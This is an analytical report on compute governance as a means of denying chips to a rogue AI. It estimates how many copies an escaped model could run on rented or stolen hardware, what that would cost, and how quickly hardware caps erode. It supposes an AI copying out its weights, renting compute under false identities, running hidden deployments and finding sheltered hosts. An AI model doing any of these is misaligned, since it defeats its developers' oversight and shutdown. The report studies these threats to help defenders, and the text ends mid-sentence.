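# Compute governance as a way to deny resources to a rogue self-improving AI

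## What denying computing power to a rogue AI means

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialized chips in warehouse-sized data centers. A handful of companies make those chips, and a few others own most of them. Compute governance is the use of control over chips and data centers to monitor, steer or stop AI activity. Most writing on the subject is about governing companies and governments, but this report is about stopping a rogue AI, a system that acts against its developers' intentions and outside their control. The questions are whether such a system would be short of chips and whether people could keep it short.

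A rogue AI needs chips to run, more chips to run more copies of itself, and probably even more to build a better successor. How much a shortage would hold it back depends a good deal on where the AI is running and what people hope to achieve by denying it chips.

### Terms

Compute means computing power, both the chips an AI runs on and the work they do. The work is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The AI company xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train its model Grok 4, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists a maximum of 1,979 trillion operations a second for one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. At that speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. The true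 times are longer because chips run below their maximum speed in practice.

Chips differ, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. Google's TPUv7 chip does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100e. The measure covers only arithmetic, but running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip can move data out of its memory, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains in detail. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100e totals therefore understate how quickly the capacity to run AI systems, including a rogue one, is growing.

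A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, takes up about 500 gigabytes when each weight is stored in half a byte, so it fits on a consumer hard drive. The case for denying a rogue AI computing power depends on the fact that chips can't be copied, while anyone with the file can copy it for almost nothing.

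Developers use compute in three ways:

- Training compute creates a model. For weeks before a new chatbot comes out, a company's machines work through an enormous pile of text.
- Experiment compute tests research ideas. An engineer trains twenty small models overnight, each on a slightly different recipe, to see which recipe deserves a big run.
- Inference compute runs a model that already exists. Someone asks a chatbot to fix a cover letter, and chips in a data center work for a few seconds.

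*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rogue AI needs inference compute to act, but it can keep operating without training compute because it already exists. To improve itself, it needs compute for experiments and eventually for training.

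### How much compute there is, and who has it

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, because buyers need three to six months to install them. The 20 million figure replaces the 15 million that Epoch AI published in January 2026, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) also reported.

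Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity chipmakers sell each quarter rose roughly sixfold during 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, which is more computing capacity than OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025.

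No published count runs to the end of 2026, but if the 20 million H100e grew 2.6-fold over the year, the stock is now a little over 50 million. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about sixty giant sites represented 12 million H100e in July, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million, though this figure is rough because some of the sites are still under construction. Guarding all sixty sites would leave out most of the world's AI compute.

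Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The companies that build the best-known models often rent the compute they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The table gives the Chip Users explorer's estimates for December 2025.

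| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% range | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own data centers |

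The five add up to about 6 million H100e, probably less than half of what was running at the time. The rest served smaller AI developers, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and many small cloud customers. Tenants also change quickly. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. A government that knew where all those chips were would still have needed to ask whose models were running on them.

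### The case for governing AI through its chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework that most later work builds on. Chips are physical objects, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which are information that people can share without limit. The paper identifies four properties of chips that help regulators.

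Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips in a big building that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because a government or a seller can stop someone from getting a physical chip, which is far harder to do with an algorithm. It is quantifiable, so people can measure it, report it and check the report. It also comes from few suppliers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, three firms make most of their fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

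Sastry and colleagues derive three uses from these properties. Visibility means knowing who is developing and running which AI systems, for instance through mandatory reports of large training runs or an international register of chips. Allocation means influencing who gets compute, either to speed up beneficial projects or to change the overall pace of progress. Enforcement means ensuring that people follow the rules. For example, a chip could have physical limits on how many others it can connect to, or a risky training run could require the consent of several parties before it starts.

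The paper acknowledges that better algorithms and hardware weaken any fixed limit, that some dangerous models need little compute, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. It also advises regulators to leave small-scale compute alone, partly to protect privacy.

### What changes when the target is the AI

Sastry and colleagues had in mind governing developers and states. All four properties are weaker when the target is a rogue AI, and detectability probably weakens most. A chip draws about 1,000 watts, and a data center uses roughly as much again for cooling and other equipment. A cluster of 100,000 chips pulls about 200 megawatts, which no grid operator could miss. A hundred chips pull 200 kilowatts, about as much as 160 American homes. A rogue AI might add even less to the load if it took over chips that someone else was already running. The exemption for small-scale compute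 is a sensible protection for ordinary users, but it would leave clusters this small unwatched.

Exclusion depends on identifying the buyer, but a rogue AI would buy computing power under somebody else's name or use a stolen password to get it without buying anything. The owners of the machines would also have to measure how much it used, because a rogue AI would not report its own use. The concentrated supply chain still gives governments some control over new chips. It gives them little control over the chips already in service, which total tens of millions of H100 equivalents, and AI chips generally last several years.

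Rules on companies also work partly by threatening executives with fines and prison terms. Such threats would probably not deter a rogue AI, although they could still deter people from hosting it. Enforcement against the AI itself means cutting off its access to computing power, physically or technically.

Denying compute to a rogue AI is in some ways easier than capping a company's compute. A company will lobby against the cap and may sue, while the owner of a hijacked data center wants the intruder gone. A rogue AI also has no legitimate business to take into account.

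Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, come closer to treating the AI as the adversary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards loss of control as the default outcome if developers build superhuman AI soon. They propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, with control of specialized chips as one of its main tools. They rate the risk of losing control as low if the world builds and uses the switch, and high if governments continue with light regulation. These ratings are their own judgment, and they favor the plan. The plan is mainly meant to prevent laboratories from building dangerous systems, and Barnett and Scher list how companies and governments should respond to an emergency among the questions that still need research.

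### Where the AI is running

An AI that is still inside the data centers its developer uses has plenty of chips. It may be a rogue deployment, a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission on the same machines as the developer's ordinary work. A developer's data centers held somewhere between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100e in 2025, and they hold more now. But people can also get to these machines and shut off their power. At OpenAI or Anthropic, both the developer and the cloud company that owns the building could act, though the hard part would be noticing that anything is wrong.

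An AI outside those walls has copied its weights out and runs on machines that it rents under a false identity or has broken into. Ordinary scarcity makes those machines harder to get. Epoch AI estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply it grows 3.4-fold, and the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30 percent by May 2026. A rogue AI needs money to rent chips, and if it steals them, a paying customer is likely to notice. Still, a tight market falls far short of denial, because anyone who pays can get chips, and even one ten-thousandth of a stock of 50 million H100e is 5,000 H100e.

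A sheltered AI has a host, a state or company that supplies it with chips and electricity and refuses to switch it off. Identity checks at cloud companies are useless against such an AI. The available tools are export controls, sanctions and pressure on the host. The framework of Sastry and colleagues applies again here, because the host is an organization that buys hardware and has something to lose. How much compute a host could offer depends heavily on the country, since about 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

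These positions can overlap. An AI that copies itself to a rented server also remains in the laboratory, so shutting down the original may solve only one of several problems.

### What denial is supposed to achieve

The most ambitious aim is to stop the AI altogether. That requires people to switch off every running copy and permanently keep every stored copy away from hardware that could run it. A copy stored on a disk uses no compute, so it remains a risk for as long as it exists. Full denial looks feasible while the AI and its weights are confined to one developer's data centers. Once the weights have left, denial fails if even one copy has enough hardware to run.

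Limiting the number of copies leaves more room for error, because partial success still helps. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the compute that factories will produce over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. With one percent of that hardware, a rogue AI could run hundreds of thousands of agents, possibly a few million. With a hundredth of one percent, it could run thousands or tens of thousands. Defenders would much rather face the smaller group, even if it were very capable.

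Denial could also slow the AI's self-improvement by limiting the compute it has for experiments. People disagree about how much, since nobody knows how far an AI could get by thinking harder about fewer experiments. A slowdown would give defenders time, which is more valuable if their own AI systems keep growing. Suppose controls held a rogue AI to a constant 5,000 H100e while the world's stock tripled every year. After two years, its share of world compute would be a ninth of what it was. The AI could still be getting stronger in absolute terms, because better methods get more capability from the same chips every year.

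## How much hardware it takes to run copies of a frontier model

Whether 5,000 H100e is a lot for a rogue AI depends on how many copies of itself it could run on them. The chips need enough memory to hold the model, and their speed determines how much work it gets done.

### Fitting the model into memory

A model's weights have to sit in the chips' fast memory while it runs. Engineers call the individual weights parameters, and the space they need is simple to work out:

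*bytes for the weights = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8*

One example is Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral AI released on October 29, 2026. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they would fill 2,100 gigabytes (GB). Quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, reduces that to 525 GB at 4 bits.

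An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so seven of them have just enough to hold the weights. In practice the minimum is one standard server with eight, because running the model takes memory beyond the weights. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, advises adding 5 percent to the size of the weights for overhead, for a total of 551 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB, leaving about 89 GB.

Published hardware requirements match the formula. Mistral's previous large model had 675 billion parameters, which take 338 GB of memory at 4 bits and 675 GB at 8 bits. Mistral AI's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512* recommends one server of H100s for the 4-bit version and one server of H200s or B200s, which have more memory, for the 8-bit version. Local AI Master also gives eight H100s as the minimum for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6.

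The leftover memory holds the conversations in progress. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and store intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recalculating them. Each conversation needs its own store, whose size varies widely with the model's design. For a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts the store for a 20,000-token conversation at about 25 GB.

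Newer designs need far less memory. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 93 layers, but only 24 of them keep a store that grows with the text. The dimensions in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* imply about 28 kilobytes per token if each stored number takes two bytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel, would then need about 3 GB. Assuming Mistral Large 4 needs about the same, the eight-chip server has room for about 30 such conversations, each of which could be a separate agent working on its own task.

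### Speed, and why one server can run many agents

Generating a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter that takes part:

*FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters*

In a traditional "dense" model, every parameter is active for every token. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. About 49 billion parameters are active for each token. (Some sources give 52 billion. CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) attributes the difference to the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.) Processing a token therefore takes about 98 billion FLOP, a twentieth of what a dense model of the same size would need.

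A mixture-of-experts design saves arithmetic but not memory. The next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. Spheron calls the belief that the design saves memory the most common misconception about these models.

At its maximum speed, one H100 could do the arithmetic for 20,000 tokens a second. Real systems get nowhere near that, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. To write one token for one user, the chips must read every active weight, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read, sets the speed limit:

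*tokens per second for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

The active weights of Mistral Large 4 take up 24.5 GB at 4 bits. Dean puts an H100's memory bandwidth at about 3.6 terabytes a second, or 28.8 for eight of them, which limits the model to just under 1,200 tokens a second. The limit for a dense model of the same total size would be 55. Actual speeds are well below the limit because the chips also have to exchange results at every layer. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, got 118 tokens a second per user from Kimi K3 on newer Nvidia chips, and 370 when a small helper model drafted several tokens at a time for the large one to check.

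Serving one user at a time wastes most of the hardware. With batching, the chips read a weight once and use it for many conversations in almost no extra time. Suppose 30 agents share the eight-chip server and between them need every expert at every step. To write one token for each agent, the chips must read all 525 GB of weights plus 89 GB of stored conversations. They can do that 47 times a second, for a total of 1,400 tokens a second. Each agent still writes five or six times as fast as a person thinks, assuming human thought runs at about 380 words a minute.

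Larger clusters are more efficient still. Sixty-four H100s wired closely together can share one copy of the weights and use the rest of their memory to hold about 1,500 conversations. If the same chips were split among eight separate servers, each server would need its own full copy of the weights, leaving room for only 240 conversations in total. By the same arithmetic, the joined cluster generates about six times as many tokens, if the connections between chips are fast enough. A rogue AI running on scattered servers would therefore get much less output from each chip than a company with a large cluster does.

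The number of copies also means little unless we know how fast each one runs. In Dean's example, a thousand powerful future chips could run either 440,000 copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The 1,000 faster copies would produce about a fifteenth as much text in total, but they might be the better choice for a problem where each step depends on the last.

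### Newer chips, a larger model and the cost

Nvidia's B200 has 192 GB of memory, so four of them can hold Mistral Large 4 with room to spare. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the quantized version runs on four B200s or B300s. Each B200 does about 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100, so the four count as 10 H100e. The newer chips reduce the number of devices a rogue AI would need, but not the number of H100e.

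Kimi K3 would take up 1,400 GB if all its weights were stored in 4 bits. Moonshot keeps some parts at higher precision, which brings the file to about 1,560 GB. Holding that in memory takes 20 H100s, or three servers in practice. A server with eight B200s has 1,536 GB, which is slightly too little, so K3 needs two of those. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which makes sense for a company with many customers, but a rogue AI could run K3 on fewer.

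EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour for actual deals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. Renting a B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The table uses $2.74 and $9.52 for hourly rent. For the cost of ownership, it uses Dean's April 2025 estimates of $40,000 per H100 and $50,000 per B200.

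| Model and chips | Number of chips | Rent per hour | Cost of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 on H100s | 8 | $22 | $320,000 |
| Mistral Large 4 on B200s | 4 | $38 | $200,000 |
| Kimi K3 on H100s | 24 | $66 | $960,000 |
| Kimi K3 on B200s | 16 | $152 | $800,000 |

The ownership figures are probably too low. Rented out at $9.52 an hour, a B200 would earn back $50,000 in about seven months, which suggests that chips have become more expensive to buy since Dean wrote.

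Mistral's prices offer a rough check on the speeds worked out above. At 1,400 tokens a second and $22 an hour, the eight-chip server produces a million tokens for about $4.30, and the 64-chip cluster would do it for about 70 cents. Mistral charges $2.09 per million output tokens, which falls between the two.

Keeping one server running costs about $530 a day, less than many freelance programmers charge, and the world's stock of roughly 50 million H100e equals about six million such servers. Controls on computing power are therefore very unlikely to stop a rogue AI of this size from running at all once its weights are outside its developer's control. It might not even need a data center. CodeReport Global describes a 2-bit version of Mistral Large 4 that needs about 512 GB of Apple's unified memory, the kind in its desktop computers. Such a machine would be slow and could serve few agents,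 and compressing the weights that much usually makes a model somewhat less capable.

The strongest closed models may be larger than either of these examples, but their developers don't publish the sizes. Epoch AI guessed in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, a range that includes Kimi K3's 104 billion.

### From chips to workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much work all these agents could do by dividing the tokens that OpenAI's models produced in a day by the tokens a person gets through in a working day.

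Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token volume in two ways. The first used hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for around 10^25 FLOP a day if the chips ran at 5 to 30 percent of their maximum speed. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second used 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, plus some allowance for other customers, and came to about 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

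It is much harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, and at that rate OpenAI was running the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may be worth less than a token of human thought. On software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI was running the equivalent of only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

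Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing by the number of chips gives about 15 workers per H100e, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 600. These figures apply only to tasks that the AI can do. Epoch AI said explicitly that GPT-5 could not have replaced 7 million employees, because people's jobs include many things it couldn't do.

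Some earlier estimates compared chips with the brain instead of counting tokens. If the brain does 10^15 operations a second, then OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day matches the computation of only about 100,000 people, a seventieth of Epoch AI's figure. Nobody knows how many operations the brain does, and there is no strong reason to think that an AI would need the same number. Counting tokens seems better, since it at least starts from what the systems produce.

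Dean's forecast, written in April 2025 for the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates what a leading company might run by the end of 2027. The company has 15 million H100e and uses 6 percent of them, about a million, to run AI researchers. Dean's summary gives about a million superintelligent copies thinking at 50 times human speed, but the detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is about the same speed. The forecast assumes that the company has designed its own chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory, and that better methods have shrunk the best model to the equivalent of a dense model with 2 trillion parameters.

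The two estimates are very different, mostly because they use different assumptions about how much a token is worth. Their figures for output are fairly close. Dean's table implies about 260 tokens a second per H100e, and Epoch AI's numbers imply about 460. The small server worked out above produces about 175.

Earlier counts used simpler methods:

- Around 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, calculated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing 10 tokens a second. The calculation assumed that running a model keeps chips as busy as training does, which is optimistic given the limits on memory bandwidth.
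- In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI could do everything people can.
- In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected that the chips used to train a future model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

All three were forecasts about companies with enormous clusters. A rogue AI might have anything from one server to a large company's fleet, so the table below covers that range. The agent counts assume copies of Mistral Large 4, each working with 100,000 tokens of text. The low end assumes separate eight-chip servers, and the high end assumes clusters of 64 chips. The worker counts use Epoch AI's ratio, with its range in brackets. The last column scales Dean's forecast for late 2027.

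| H100e | Rent per day at $2.74 an hour | Agents running at once | Human-equivalent workers | Copies at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $530 | 30 | 120 (7–5,000) | None: less than one of the forecast's chips |
| 1,000 | $66,000 | 4,000–24,000 | 15,000 (800–600,000) | 600–1,000 |
| 10,000 | $660,000 | 40,000–240,000 | 150,000 (8,000–6 million) | 6,000–10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $66 million | 4–24 million | 15 million (800,000–600 million) | 600,000–1 million |

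Epoch AI estimated that the frontier AI companies have around 10,000 staff in total. At Epoch's central ratio, about 700 H100e would supply that many AI workers, although research also takes computing power for experiments. Limiting a rogue AI to 1,000 H100e would be a great achievement, but the AI could still have a workforce the size of a large company's.

These results depend most on the number of tokens per unit of work. Epoch AI's figures for one working day range from 240,000 to 8 million tokens, a 33-fold difference. The number of active parameters and the share of a chip's speed that the model uses can each change the results by about a factor of six. The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability is also falling, so the same chips will support more capable workers later.

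Long reasoning reduces the number of workers that the same hardware can support. Models now often write out pages of thought before they act, and many use several million tokens on an average task in one popular test of coding agents. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports that its model used 47 percent fewer tokens per task on that test than GLM-5.3, a Chinese rival with about the same score. So the choice of model alone can nearly double the work a server does. Harder problems could have a much larger effect. If a task needs 100 times as much reasoning as the ones behind Epoch AI's estimate, 1,000 H100e would support 150 workers instead of 15,000. Long reasoning also takes up more of the memory that holds conversations, so fewer agents fit on each server.

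## How fast the hardware needed for a given ability shrinks

Mistral Large 4 needs eight H100s today, but an equally capable model will probably run on fewer next year. A limit on a rogue AI's hardware therefore weakens over time unless somebody keeps tightening it. Developers store weights in fewer bits, distill large models into small ones, and find better architectures and training methods, while chipmakers build better chips. Some of these savings will soon run out, but others could continue for years.

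### Where the savings come from

Quantization rounds a model's weights to a smaller set of possible values. A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values, an 8-bit weight 256, and a 4-bit weight 16. At 8 bits the loss of ability is usually too small to matter. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that rounding to 4 bits typically lowers a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, by 1 to 3 points. For comparison, the best model that fit on a laptop in May 2026 scored 47.

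Below 4 bits, rounding every weight equally does more damage, so people round some weights more than others. A popular version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash keeps the most sensitive parts at 8 bits and rounds the experts, which hold most of the weights, to about 2 bits. All 284 billion weights then fit in 81 GB, an average of 2.3 bits each, and the article describes the loss of quality as slightly larger than at 4 bits.

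Quantization can't shrink models much further. As the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), it can't go below one bit per weight. A model already stored at 4 bits can shrink by at most another factor of four, and one that averages 2.3 bits by at most a factor of 2.3.

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model learns from worked answers it could not have produced itself. In September 2024, Qwen2.5 32B, a Chinese open model, answered 47 percent of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Four months later, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on answers from its own much larger model, R1, and the result scored 62 percent. Both scores appear in data Epoch AI collected for a study of gaming hardware.

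Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason running a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. If so, the savings depend on someone continuing to build better large models. A rogue AI with some training compute could distill itself into a smaller copy, but the copy would rarely be better than the original. To keep gaining this way, it would need other people's newer models. It could probably use them, because companies publish some and sell access to others.

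Better architectures also reduce the hardware needed. A laptop generates 8 to 12 tokens a second with a dense 70-billion-parameter model, but 40 to 60 with gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. Better training has helped at least as much. In May 2024 the best model for a 128 GB laptop was Llama 3 70B, which took up about 40 GB and scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index. Two years later, Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and took up 15 GB.

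Newer models can also reach an answer with less text. Epoch AI found that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. The cost fell only about threefold because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was more expensive.

The compute needed for training has fallen as well. Nanochat, a small open project, matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight H100s. This training costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes roughly splits this 600-fold drop into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning software to the chips, and 8-fold from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the improvement is 100-fold in seven years,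 or just under twofold a year. Byrnes wrote the analysis quickly and claims no expertise in training language models, so the split is only a plausible guess.

Finally, chips are improving. Performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. This weakens a limit on the number of chips or on spending. It has much less effect on a limit measured in H100e, though such a limit would still weaken somewhat because H100e understates how well newer chips run agents.

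### How far small hardware lags behind the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any size. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory. It can hold about 40 billion weights at 4 bits each, with room left for an 8,000-token conversation and other overhead. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the scores of the best small models and another to the scores of the best models overall, then measured how many months apart the lines were.

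The small models were 6.3 months behind the best AI on the Artificial Analysis index, just over 7 months behind on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months behind on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. So a single gaming card could run a model that did about as well on these tests as the best AI had 6 to 12 months earlier.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, perform better when their size is not limited. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so that gap is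 almost seven months of progress, and the six-month figure seems more accurate.

Results from later in 2026 are similar. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed models of each era. It took 8.5 months for models that reason at length, and 4.8 to 6 months for models that work as agents. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity figure, from October, is probably the most relevant to a rogue AI that needs to break into machines.

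These estimates of the lag are probably too low. Developers tend to tune open models, especially small ones, to public benchmarks, and open models do worse on private tests. The comparison may also omit the strongest closed models because they have not been released yet. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a delay of about 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. An AI that escaped from a laboratory before its public release would start with the abilities of these unreleased models.

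Small hardware also handles long tasks badly. If a model writes 20,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the stored conversation grows from about 7 GB to 16 GB, which leaves room on the gaming card for only about 25 billion weights. Laptops generate text 30 to 50 percent more slowly after about 10,000 tokens. Even large open models may be worse at long tasks than their scores suggest. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could outscore Fable 5 on their own agent tests, but still preferred Fable for their daily work. A rogue AI would have to carry out long projects with nobody correcting it, so a lag of a year or more for a single gaming card seems more likely than six months.

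### How fast the cost of a given ability falls

Prices give a rough estimate of how much less hardware a task needs each year, which a lag doesn't measure directly. In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of six benchmarks. The price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest drops all began after January 2024, so they may not last. The study used prices per token and left out reasoning models, which write far more tokens.

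Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, including all the tokens used. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and from companies cutting their margins. To remove the effect of margins, they looked only at open models, which many cloud companies can compete to offer, and then divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining fall, about threefold a year, is their estimate of the effect of better methods.

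The rate varies widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Software engineering is closer to what a rogue AI would do than answering science questions is, but Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 prices for it, too few to rule out no progress.

More recently, in September 2026, Epoch AI reported a 13-fold fall in price over a year. For a rogue AI with a fixed set of chips, threefold is probably the better guide, because cheaper chips and lower margins wouldn't help it. Tenfold is pessimistic but credible, given the rapid drops at the highest scores.

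### How long a cap would last

Suppose a task needs 1,000 chips today and a cap allows a rogue AI only 16. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it drops to 333 chips after one year, 111 after two, 37 after three and 12 after four. The cap stops working shortly before the end of the fourth year. In general:

*years the cap lasts = log(chips needed today ÷ chips allowed) ÷ log(yearly reduction factor)*

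The ratio here is 62.5, so the cap lasts 3.8 years if the hardware needed shrinks threefold a year and 1.8 years if it shrinks tenfold. The table shows how many years a 16-chip cap would last for tasks of different sizes.

| Yearly fall in hardware needed | Task needs 1,000 chips today | Task needs 10,000 chips today | Task needs 100,000 chips today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.8 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
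| 5-fold | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

Lowering the cap makes it last only a little longer. Cutting it from 16 chips to 8 adds about seven and a half months if the hardware needed for a given ability shrinks threefold a year, and less than four months if it shrinks tenfold. The rate of progress matters much more. If governments could slow the spread of better methods enough to bring a tenfold rate down to threefold, the original cap would last about twice as long.

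The calculation is most reliable for how much work chips can do. At the central ratio from Epoch AI's worker estimate, 1,000 H100e supports about 15,000 human-equivalent workers. After 3.8 years of threefold annual progress, 16 H100e would support the same workforce. The minimum hardware needed to run one copy may fall at a different rate, because it depends on memory rather than arithmetic.

### How low the requirement could go

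If the number of chips needed for a given task falls by a factor of three each year, a task that needs 1,000 chips today would need only one after 6.3 years. Nobody knows whether progress can continue that far, but the human brain shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed. One method counts the signals that pass between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between those cells, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, matching the brain would take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. Carlsmith also scaled up from computer models of parts of the visual system and used the brain's energy use to look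 for upper limits on its computation.

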